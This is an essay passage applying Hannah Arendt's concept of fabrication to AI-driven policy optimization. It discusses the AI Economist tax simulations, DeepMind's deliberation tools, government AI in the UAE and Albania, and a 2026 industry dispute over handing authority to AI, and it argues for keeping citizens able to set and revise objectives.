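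City officials don't need to start with a particular charge in mind. They specify the score and the search finds the policy, which may be one that none of them would have thought of, such as a charge that peaks at 7:40 on two bridges. Officials had weighted their aims before, as McNaughton did with his percentages for Vietnam, but they had to come up with the options themselves.

### Three people and two scores

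Suppose a society of three people has to choose between two tax policies. Policy A leaves them with incomes of 10, 20 and 90, and policy B with 20, 30 and 50. If the policies are scored by total income, A scores higher, with 120 to B's 100.

The officials may also want the score to reflect how equal the incomes are. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is zero when everyone has the same income. It is the sum of the gaps between each pair of people, divided by the number of people times the total income. Under A the gaps are 10, 70 and 80, so the coefficient is 160 / (3 × 120), or about 0.44. Under B it is 60 / (3 × 100), or 0.2. With three people the coefficient cannot exceed two thirds, so multiplying it by 1.5 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a measure of equality. If the score is total income times this measure, A scores 40 and B scores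 70.

A search would not stop at the two policies the officials had thought of. It might also try policy C, which gives everyone 25.

| Policy | Incomes | Total income | Gini coefficient | Equality | Total × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 90 | 120 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 40 |
| B | 20, 30, 50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 70 |
| C | 25, 25, 25 | 75 | 0 | 1 | 75 |

C ranks above B on the second score, although two of the three people are poorer under C and total income is a quarter lower. Officials who dislike this result can change the score, but then they are judging it by which policy it ranks first, although they had meant to use it to evaluate the policies.

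The multiplier of 1.5 determines the winner, although it looks like a technical detail. A comes first with any multiplier below 0.6, B between 0.6 and 1.25, and C above 1.25. More data about the three people couldn't show which multiplier is right, because it expresses how much income they should give up for the sake of equality.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at the software company Salesforce, applied this procedure to income tax. Simulated workers on a small map gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. They learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever has raised its reward. Another program, the planner, learned in the same way to set the tax rate for each income bracket.

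Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, a later paper with the same main title, give each worker's utility as

*u* = (*C*^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

Here *C* is the worker's money, *L* is the worker's total effort so far, and η controls how quickly extra money loses its value. With η at 0.5, 21 more coins add 2 units of utility for a worker who has 100 coins, but only about 1 unit for a worker who has 400.

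The planner's reward was the rise in social welfare, which the researchers defined in two ways. One was productivity times equality, as in the example of the three people. The other was an average of the workers' utilities, in which a worker who earned half as much before tax counted twice as heavily. The planner could observe trades but not the workers' skill levels. The simulation shared the tax revenue equally among the workers.

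The workers had to learn too, because people behave differently once a policy changes, so a model that fits past data can mislead a government. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection famous in the 1970s. But when the workers and the planner learn at the same time, each has to adapt to the other's changing behavior. To make this easier, the researchers first exposed the workers to random taxes, so that they had adapted to many rates before the planner began to optimize. They wrote that their method therefore does not suffer from Lucas's objection. This is true inside the simulation, but the method works outside it only if real workers would adapt in the same ways.

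The simulated workers learned at least one familiar way to lower their taxes, by shifting income between tax periods. The planner still did well. In a very simple economy, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived the best tax rates, it arrived at nearly the same rates. The full simulation in the 2021 paper ran for ten tax years of 100 days each, with four or ten workers. On one map with four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by 8 percent on average utility and by 12 percent on productivity times equality.

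The 2020 paper reported that, in simulation, a tax schedule with a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low earners scored 16 percent higher than Saez's on productivity times equality. Zheng and colleagues then tried the schedule on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. With human players, it did about as well as Saez's on productivity and equality, and better on the score that gave extra weight to low incomes. So the 16 percent advantage did not clearly carry over from simulated workers to real ones.

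The 2021 paper warns that its conclusions "are not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies". *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which extended the method to the COVID-19 pandemic, also does not endorse its policies for actual policymaking. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ranking of the tax policies depends on the choice of social welfare function and on the assumption that people respond only in the ways the model allows. Real taxpayers can also emigrate, hire an accountant or campaign against the tax.

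### Optimizing for votes and approval

Researchers can ask people which outcome they prefer and use their answers as the score, instead of writing a formula for social welfare. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this in a game about sharing money. Players started with unequal amounts and chose how much to put into a common fund. A rule then determined how much of the proceeds each player got back. The players played for real money under two rules, one designed by an AI system and one by humans, and voted for the one they preferred.

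DeepMind trained its system to win this vote. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality and penalized free riders, who kept their money and hoped to benefit from other people's contributions. It was more popular than several standard rules and rules that human players had designed. A rule can do both if it pays people according to the share of their own money they contribute. For example, a player who starts with 4 coins and gives all of them then gets more back than one who starts with 10 and gives 5.

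Voting avoids the problem of choosing a multiplier, but a majority can choose a policy that leaves someone with nothing. Among the three people in the tax example, B would beat both A and C by two votes to one. It would lose to a policy that gave them 35, 45 and 0, since two of the three would gain from it. DeepMind's rule helped the players who had started with less, but optimizing for majority support does not inherently protect the minority.

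DeepMind's next experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), used language models to mediate between people's opinions. The system was named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas and his theory of how people reach an understanding by talking. Members of a group wrote down their views on a social or political issue. The system drafted a statement that all of them might endorse, the members criticized the draft, and the system revised it. According to a summary of the paper, the objective was to maximize the group's approval ratings.

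The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Many changed their minds during the process, and their views moved closer together.

A vague statement can win high approval without doing much to help decide a policy. In a city with money for 500 homes, nearly everyone could endorse the statement that all neighborhoods deserve fair treatment, but the council still would not know where to build. The participants did rate the system's statements as clearer and more informative than the mediators', which suggests that the statements were not just platitudes. But the participants only rated statements and did not have to live with a decision afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, notes that researchers have demonstrated many such tools but done relatively little to test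 whether they work.

### Language models as taxpayers

Since 2025, researchers have rebuilt the AI Economist with language models. The workers in the original simulation were trained only to raise their own utility on a small map. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a researcher can describe a person to it and ask how much that person would work under a given tax.

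*LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulation of 100 workers, all run by the same small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers drew the workers' skills from a distribution fitted to American census data for 2023. Another language model acted as the tax planner. A typical run lasted 3,000 steps, or about 23 tax years of 128 steps each. The researchers also studied what happened when the workers could vote.

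They compared the planner with American taxes and with Saez's formula, which they applied once at the start of each run. The planner can revise its rates every year, so it may beat the formula only because it gets more chances to adjust. A finance ministry that uses the formula could also recalculate it every year.

A language model also served as the planner in *TaxAgent* (2025), which compared four tax systems in a simulation. The model's taxes produced the best social outcome of the four, ahead of Saez's, and made incomes more equal without much loss of productivity.

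These workers sound more like people than the ones who gathered wood and stone, but they may not respond to taxes as people do. A model trained on thousands of articles about tax cuts may repeat what the articles predicted instead of doing what a plumber in Ohio would do. Since one model plays all 100 workers, they may also share the same blind spots, and simulating more workers would not fix this. To find out whether the workers respond realistically, researchers would have to forecast the effects of a real tax change before it happens and then check the forecast against the results. Beating Saez's formula inside another simulation would not show this.

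### AI in government

Governments already use AI, but mostly for parts of policymaking other than the search for an optimal policy. The United Arab Emirates has announced the most far-reaching plans for using it in lawmaking. In November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, a minister of state and the secretary-general of the cabinet, described a "legislative intelligence" system that is still in development. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the government hopes to make it available to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists next year and to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent.

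The system is meant to connect legislation with court rulings, public services and public opinion. It would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. After a law takes effect, it would track enforcement and assess its impact in real time. This comes close to the cycle of deploying, measuring and adjusting, with people in charge of the drafts.

Al Hammadi also said that lawmakers should judge legislation by its effect on people's quality of life. To turn that aim into an objective function, somebody would still have to decide how much a shorter commute counts against a cheaper apartment. She said that if an AI agent processes and issues trade licenses, for example, the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. Al Bayan also reports that the government wants to shift half of its work within two years to AI that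 carries out tasks by itself.

In December 2026 the UAE cabinet issued a decree-law on the use of AI by federal bodies. According to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, these bodies may now use AI in making decisions without amending each separate law. AI may analyze and recommend but may not exercise discretionary powers, which the law leaves to an official's judgment. People must be told when AI has played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to challenge it. How much this protects them depends on how officials treat the recommendations, since an official who approves two hundred a day is probably not using much judgment.

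Albania's example is better known but has achieved less. Its government launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year. DW quotes Prime Minister Edi Rama as promising that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent". The promise was still unfulfilled in August 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports Rama as saying that Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders.

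Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert who spoke to DW, sees no public evidence that Diella has become an autonomous decision-maker. People still run Albanian procurement. The Albanian Government says it has moved purchasing from ministries and main agencies to a Central Purchasing Operator, and it attributes many past failings to a lack of expertise rather than corruption.

The agency that developed Diella is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favor of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) calls the coincidence ironic. The accusations concern the officials, not the software, but an official who controls the software that scores bids could rig a tender by changing the scores. Rama continued to defend the project. According to the Kosovo newspaper Zëri's *Rama*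 (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

### The dispute of November 2026

While these governments kept officials formally in charge, the leaders of AI companies were arguing about whether people should stay in charge at all. On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) wrote that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

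Mills presents an argument for handing authority to AI that starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

Executives at rival companies had already attacked the idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the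 expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

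Amodei answered the same day in a post that Castro quotes, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions faster. Axios stood by its report.

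Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Everyone involved had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

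None of the executives defended government by AI. Its reported supporters are anonymous, and the one leader whom critics associated with the idea rejected it. The executives disagreed more about whose words matched their products than about government by AI.

Amodei's reply depends on a distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks the second is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives, but he would slow or stop it where, for example, it threatens severe job losses or lets AI build its own successors without enough supervision.

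The distinction is clear for a car that takes its passengers where they have asked to go, but it is harder to apply to public policy. A program that completes the task of setting tax rates also helps govern everyone who pays those taxes. In a 2024 essay, Amodei himself had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He noted that the systems could derive this judgment from human values. But the three people choosing between tax policies also have human values, and they may still disagree about the multiplier.

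## Is governing by AI optimization fabrication in Arendt's sense?

Arendt never discussed a government that uses a computer to search for policies. Whether she would have called this fabrication depends on how many of the seven features of carpentry it has, which varies with how the government uses AI.

Suppose a finance ministry uses a search like the one in the AI Economist to design a tax schedule, which a legislature then debates and enacts. In a second case, a city lets a program reset its congestion charge every night, and nobody approves the new prices. In a third, citizens discuss an issue with the help of a system like the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that all of them might endorse.

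| Feature of fabrication | Tax schedule | Self-adjusting road charge | Aid to deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fixed beforehand | A score, then a finished schedule | A score only | None for the outcome |
| Material to work upon | Simulated workers, then taxpayers | Drivers | Drafts |
| Maker can work alone | During the search | Yes | No |
| Means chosen for an end | Yes | Yes | In the drafting |
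| Definite finish | When the law passes | No | For the statement only |
| Durable product | A statute | No | A text |
| Freedom to destroy it | Repeal | Partly | Yes |

The search for a tax schedule fits Arendt's idea of fabrication almost exactly. Simulated workers are even easier to work with than wood, since programmers can delete them and start again thousands of times without harming anyone. When the search stops, the ministry has a finished product. But the schedule then goes to a legislature as a bill, and the members can ask for something else, much as the delegates in Philadelphia rejected parts of Madison's plan. The ministry has therefore fabricated only a proposal, and the legislators are engaged in what Arendt calls action when they argue about it.

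This verdict depends on what the legislators can change. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, counts deciding how to distribute tax money, by negotiating and voting, as action in Arendt's sense, but not distributing it through forms and tax programs. When an optimizing search produces the tax schedule, much of the decision about how to distribute the money lies in the score, for example in the multiplier for equality. If members can only vote yes or no on a finished schedule, the programmers have already made a large part of the decision that Ohly assigns to parliament. Parliament keeps that part of the decision if members can change the multiplier and have the ministry run the search again.

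By Arendt's own criterion, the road charge is not fabrication. She thought a definite end was enough to distinguish fabrication from every other activity, and the charge has no definite end. It also has no durable product, because each day's prices replace the previous day's. It is closer to the continuous process she saw in automated factories. Still, it shares the features that made her object to fabrication in politics. The program measures drivers as a carpenter measures boards, and it doesn't need anyone's agreement. Bringing back last month's prices would not give a driver back the job he turned down because of the charge.

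Arendt sometimes used "fabrication" more loosely. She wrote of "the fabrication of mankind" under regimes whose terror had no end point, and she used the word because those regimes treated people as material. A road charge would also count as fabrication in this looser sense, though it has nothing else in common with terror.

The aid to deliberation is not fabrication. It shapes a draft, which the participants can criticize or throw away, and the result is something like the minutes of the tenants' union, a piece of work that helps people act. The participants act less fully than the union's members, though, because they write to the system instead of arguing with one another. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), which compares algorithms with Arendt's account of politics, Lisa Herzog accepts that computation may help a group see what its members think, but insists that they still have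 to make sense of the results together. If officials adopted the winning statement as policy without further discussion, the process would become fabrication, because the participants' opinions would be raw material for producing consent.

Charlton (2025), in *Arendt among the machines*, finds that much of what people do on digital platforms, such as influencing on social media, is hard to classify as either labor or work in Arendt's sense. He uses her three activities to examine how a technology affects political freedom. The seven features also seem better suited to that purpose than to testing for fabrication. The road charge fails the test, yet its drivers have less say than the people whose tax schedule largely passes it.

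### A score is not a blueprint

A defender of optimization could object that even the tax schedule is a doubtful case of fabrication. A carpenter's drawing shows what the table will look like, but a score only ranks the results. An official who wants shorter journeys may have no picture of the city, unlike Plato's philosopher, who knew what a just city looked like.

Arendt wrote that there is "no great difference" between using Plato's ideas as models and using them as yardsticks. If she was right, a score can take the place of a blueprint, because a score is a yardstick. But people can also measure something with a yardstick and leave the rebuilding to somebody else, as a court does.

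An optimizing search removes this gap between measuring and rebuilding. Once officials have chosen the list of policies, the score and the model of how people will respond, they have also determined which policy wins, apart from ties, just as writing down 417 × 38 determines the product before anyone works it out. The score then serves as a blueprint, even though nobody has seen the result.

In one respect a formula is worse than a blueprint, because few residents could tell from a formula that it will remove their bus stop, whereas they can notice that a drawing of a planned suburb doesn't have one.

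How much the council has left to decide depends on how the city uses the score. Suppose ten bridges lead to the center and each can have one of five prices, which makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. If the city only requires that the average journey take less than half an hour, perhaps 200,000 combinations qualify, and the council can argue about which of them is fairest. The council has nothing left to discuss if the city adopts whichever combination scores highest. A search can also return a range of policies with their benefits and drawbacks, but they have to be real alternatives, unlike the three options that the problem-solvers liked to present.

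So Arendt's remark is right about a score that officials fix in advance and then maximize, but not about one that citizens have argued over and can revise after seeing its results.

In *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, Smuha (2022) compares governing with AI to fabrication. Smuha argues that using AI requires somebody to codify the good that the system should attain, and recalls Arendt's warning about people who approach politics as a sculptor approaches stone, with the statue already in mind. The comparison is not quite right, since a sculptor can picture the statue. Smuha also makes a point that does not depend on it, which is that the developers who decide what counts as an improvement often work for private companies, so nobody debates their decisions publicly, even when a government uses the system. Smuha accepts some uses of optimization, and sees no grave concern in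 using AI to improve production in a factory.

A model of society, however good, doesn't settle what to do. Real Life's *False Positivism* points out that the same model supported both a call to shrink prisons and a demand to expand their operations, each in the name of "flattening the curve".

### Three complaints about one bridge

Rule by nobody and acting into nature, two other descriptions Arendt used, might suit governing by AI better than fabrication does. They lead to different complaints. For example, a cleaner who drives across one of the ten bridges at 5:30 every morning might find that the price of crossing has doubled overnight.

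If the road charge is fabrication, she objects that the city decided what the charge was for without asking people like her, and the remedy is to give them a share in setting the score. If it is rule by nobody, she objects that no one can explain the new price or lower it, and she needs an official with the authority to do both. If it is acting into nature, the trouble is that the program has started something nobody foresaw. Trucks now avoid the bridge and drive past a school, and the next city's program has raised its own charge in response. The best remedy in this case is to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum price, a trial on a single bridge, or an agreement between the two cities.

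These complaints can all be true at once, and a city could deal with one and ignore the others. A good appeals officer might refund the cleaner's money every week without giving her a say in the purpose of the charge. Or the cleaner might help write the score and still find no one to correct a mistake in her bill.

Rule by nobody fits the self-adjusting charge best. Herzog observes that it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm. Even a clerk who sticks to the rules can listen, but someone facing an algorithm can only guess which inputs would produce a better result. Smuha adds that people must first find out that a system has classified them and then show that it made an error. Ohly imagines an office that uses the same language model to reject applications and handle appeals. An applicant could go through the whole procedure without anyone considering her case.

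Saying that nobody rules overlooks the people who wrote the score, bought the software and left it running. Heilbrunn (2026) gives a more accurate account in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, arguing that algorithmic governance changes the conditions under which people can exercise responsibility but does not eliminate it. The difference matters in practice because an official who wants to favor a friend could avoid blame if everyone believed that the computer had decided.

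Acting into nature fits less well. Herzog warns that algorithms "going wild" can be as unpredictable as human action, without promising and forgiveness to correct them. But the people who run the algorithms can still make promises, as the two cities would if they agreed on a maximum price. A city can also switch off a road charge. The description fits better as systems get harder to switch off, for example when several have adapted to one another and a city has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

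Drivers are not nature, either. They may read about the charge in the newspaper and decide together to park on the mayor's street.

### Steering people without force

Arendt expected politics as fabrication to involve violence, but an optimizing government may need hardly any. It can steer people by changing a price, reordering a list of options or sending a well-timed message. None of this is violence in her narrow sense, and the better a government steers, the fewer police it might send out.

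Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, made this difference central to *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies collect data about people's behavior to predict it, then find it profitable to shape that behavior so the predictions come true. She calls this power instrumentarian and contrasts it with totalitarian power, which worked through violence. Her account is close to Arendt's worry that theories of behaviorism could become true. It mostly concerns companies, but a city that resets its prices every night in response to the previous day's driving uses a similar method.

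If Arendt was right, steering people weakens their power, by which she meant what they can do together. In *Against Digital Worldlessness*, Ziarek calls a loss of shared reality "digital worldlessness". Arendt had argued that we know the world is real partly because others see the same things from different positions. Ziarek thinks that technologies that turn people into data profiles weaken this common world. The profiles are built from correlations, so they mostly cut across the groups people know they belong to. A political campaign can send each voter a different advertisement. Researchers disagree about how many votes such advertisements change, but voters who never see the same one will find it harder to argue about what the candidate said.

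The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Lecture I* (2024) that older forms of government had the accidental virtue that people living under them could usually find one another and protest. If people could resist and chose not to, they showed at least some acceptance of the government. Algorithmic government makes it easier to take away the shared experience that collective action depends on. Lazar adds that this makes authoritarian rule more likely, though not inevitable.

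Before the Montgomery bus boycott, Black passengers all faced the same humiliating rules, and everyone on the bus could see it. If a program had instead offered each passenger a different fare and seat, based on what that person would put up with, the treatment might have been just as unfair, but each passenger would have had to discover that the others had a grievance too.

Such a government still uses force. A driver who refuses to pay the road charge will be fined and may eventually have the car towed. A government can also use software to decide whom to investigate. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) discusses the Dutch system SyRI, which searched linked personal data for signs of welfare fraud. It discriminated against minorities and did not comply with the right to privacy. Ziarek faults accounts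 such as Zuboff's for neglecting how the new methods continue a long history of racial profiling. In her view, their effects therefore depend a good deal on who was under suspicion before.

Removing people from a dataset is also comparable to breaking up a bad table, though it physically hurts no one. Smuha describes how IBM tried to make its facial recognition fairer by collecting a more diverse set of faces. Workers labeled each face as male or female, and anyone who seemed to fit neither label was removed from the data. If a city's model of its residents similarly leaves some of them out, a policy can fail those people entirely and still score well in the model.

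### Plato and the black box

Many critics of unaccountable software demand that its owners open the black box, or reveal how it works. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) argue that this demand repeats the mistake Arendt attributed to Plato. These critics assume that the politics of an algorithm lies hidden in its code, and that the public, like the prisoners in Plato's cave, sees only shadows.

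Longo and Kudina call this a category mistake and borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the libraries and colleges and asks where the university is. Similarly, someone who has read all the code may still ask what is politically at stake, because that depends on how people interpret, contest and judge what the system does. Ride-hailing drivers have worked out tactics for surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Users have also asked ChatGPT to describe them and posted the answers online, where some noticed that it had given everyone much the same compliments.

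These users offer some comfort to anyone who shares Lazar's worry. The chatbot spoke to each of them separately, but they created a shared experience by comparing notes. Passengers with individual fares could do this too, if they thought of it and had somewhere to meet.

But the ride-hailing drivers learned to live with a price without changing the formula, which is far less than helping to set the price. The comparison with Plato also fits some demands for openness better than others. It fits when a government has a panel of experts inspect the code, announce that the system is fair and consider the argument closed, but not when a taxpayer asks to see the multiplier. Officials set that number, and publishing it brings it into the public realm, where people can say that it is too low without a philosopher's training.

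Ziarek takes a position between these two. She lists decisions that developers could explain in ordinary language but usually keep from public judgment, including the choice of problem, its mathematical form and the data. She also thinks transparency would not be enough. Even if every citizen learned to read code, they would still need an opportunity to object and someone obliged to answer. Learning the multiplier, for example, does not give the taxpayer a way to challenge it.

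### Could a machine act?

If an AI system could act in Arendt's sense, government by AI might be politics with a new kind of participant rather than fabrication. Ohly argues that an AI system cannot act in this sense. He says a language model cannot share an opinion, and that anything new it seems to produce is an effect of its program and training data. He also says it is not a distinct someone, since the same model talks to many users at once and adapts to each.

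Some of Ohly's evidence is weak. He mentions that ChatGPT summarizes opposing views instead of taking a side, but its developers trained it to do that and could train it differently. His argument from causes may also apply to people, because upbringing and experience shape their opinions too. Ohly replies that a child adapts to others as an individual who was distinct from the beginning. This reply closely follows Arendt's idea of natality, so it will mainly persuade those who already accept that idea. Ansari and Mahdanian, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Political Subjectivity*, likewise hold that algorithms cannot begin anything, because they lack lived experience and any concern for being with others.

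Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, leave the possibility open. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that a future AI system could have both capacities without feelings, and would then be a person with valid claims of its own. They do not think current systems have these capacities or that future ones will acquire them by accident.

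Even if they are right, that would not justify letting such a system govern. Arendt's objection to Plato's philosopher-king did not depend on his being unable to act. A machine that could act would be one more participant among equals and would have to persuade the others.

Ohly's criticism of government by AI applies whether or not machines can act. He imagines a country that abolishes elections because an AI predicts what citizens will want more accurately than they can. If the prediction conflicts with what they want today, the government has to enforce the prediction. If asked why anyone should trust it, the government can only point to the system's record, which the system itself has certified. Ohly writes that such a government "does not act, it produces". He thinks political freedom includes the freedom to elect people we will regret in eight months. A more accurate forecast would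 not restore that freedom and might make it easier to take away.

### The case for delegating

Better administration saves lives, and this is a good argument from defenders of optimization that Arendt's readers tend to overlook. Suppose a program that decides where ambulances wait can shorten the average response by two minutes. Some people will survive heart attacks that would otherwise have killed them, and it would be perverse to refuse the program because a town meeting better expresses human plurality. Arendt's test from Toronto supports using the program, because where an ambulance should wait looks like a question for administrators.

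But it is not entirely that kind of question. Suppose the county receives 9,000 calls a year from the town and 1,000 from the villages. Under one plan, ambulances reach the town in 6 minutes and the villages in 30, for an average of (9,000 × 6 + 1,000 × 30) / 10,000, or 8.4 minutes. Under another, they reach the town in 8 minutes and the villages in 14, for an average of 8.6. A program that minimizes the average will choose the first plan, which saves 12 seconds on average but makes the villagers wait 16 minutes longer. The program has correctly done what the county set it to do, but the villagers should be able to discuss whether minimizing the average was the right goal.

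Mökander and Schroeder consider the drawbacks of optimization when the system works as it should. In their thought experiment, a state uses AI to find the tax policy that best reduces economic inequality. They conclude that this is feasible, but that it would exclude competing political values, override people's sense of obligation to one another, and undermine their understanding of themselves as self-determining. The trouble with such systems is that they work "too well", a phrase Arendt used about mild tyrants.

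The same authors also defend optimization. An AI system needs an explicit objective, so a government that uses AI has to state its aims, and citizens can then dispute them. This is an advantage over a minister who promises a "fair" tax system and lets each audience decide what that means. But citizens can debate the objective only if the government publishes it. McNaughton assigned exact percentages to the American aims in Vietnam, and the public learned of them from a leak.

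Mökander and Schroeder also summarize Sparks and Jayaram's argument in "Rule by Automation" that people depend less on the arbitrary will of officials when software applies the rules instead. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that we should support automation for the same reasons we support the rule of law. They have a point, especially for people whom officials have treated badly. But some discretion moves to whoever writes the software, and that person may be harder to find than the official was.

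Citizens may also choose to delegate. If the county's voters decide after a debate to let the program place the ambulances, they have acted together, and the program carries out their decision. Arendt could hardly object to this as long as they can change their minds. A promise to follow the program for two years, unlike a promise to follow it forever, resembles her "islands of certainty". Delegation can also leave people more time for politics, as Herzog acknowledges, though Arendt doubted that they would use the time that way.

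A legal right to change one's mind is not enough to make it possible. Athens recovered quickly from its mild tyrant, but the loss of ability that Arendt feared is a more concrete danger with software. After ten years, the county may have nobody left who knows how to place an ambulance without the program, and then voters can't end the arrangement without putting the ambulance service at risk.

### Who sets the score

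Most of the arguments about AI and fabrication concern who chooses the objective and whether anyone can reopen that choice. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) treats this as a constitutional question. It criticizes both the European approach, which relies on individual rights, and the more decentralized American one for avoiding the question of who has legitimate authority over such systems. For example, a driver may have a right to privacy and to an explanation but no part in deciding what the road charge is for.

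Citizens could take part in this without understanding the mathematics. Before adopting a score, a council could publish the policy that ranks first under each of several versions. Any villager can understand a choice between two sets of ambulance times, for instance. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* suggests that AI could help, since a machine that can make important decisions should also be able to scrutinize them. A neighborhood association might use its own program to test what would happen if the score gave more weight to early-morning drivers.

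Some people already use data in this way. Ziarek describes the movement Data 4 Black Lives, which writes of "Data as collective action" in its manifesto. Daniel Brennan, in a paper that Berkowitz (2022) introduces in *Arendt and Big Data*, finds a similar ambivalence in Arendt's thought. He warns that big data may reduce people to something calculable and therefore easy to manipulate, but also hopes that it could help them question what they believe about themselves and the world. For example, figures on who pays the most to cross a bridge could help the city raise the price or help drivers fight it.

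A score can only contain aims that somebody has thought of. Herzog writes that algorithms may find new means but not new ends. Her example is drug addiction, which people treated as a purely medical problem until political struggles drew attention to the social conditions behind it. No program that minimized relapses would have proposed this change. Herzog's claim may be too strong for current AI systems, which can easily suggest aims their users had not considered. But a suggestion becomes a public aim only when people take it up, and an optimizer with a fixed score will not optimize for anything its score leaves out.

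Reopening the score is also harder than it sounds, because people rarely face a single large decision to hand over control. Herzog describes how algorithms can spread gradually, each one harmless by itself. In her example, a team of local officials meets every day to divide up their cases. A program that assigns the cases would save half an hour, but it would also end the only occasion when one of them might have said that they were helping people in the wrong way. She expects lower-ranking workers and people who depend on public services to lose such meetings first, while executives keep theirs.

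A program can also revise its prices every night, while a council may meet once a month and take a year to change a policy. One answer is to let each score expire after a fixed period unless the council votes to renew it. The cleaner on the bridge would then know when the council was due to consider the score, and she would not have to start a campaign to get it onto the agenda. The council might still renew the score without reading it, as legislatures often do with laws that expire.
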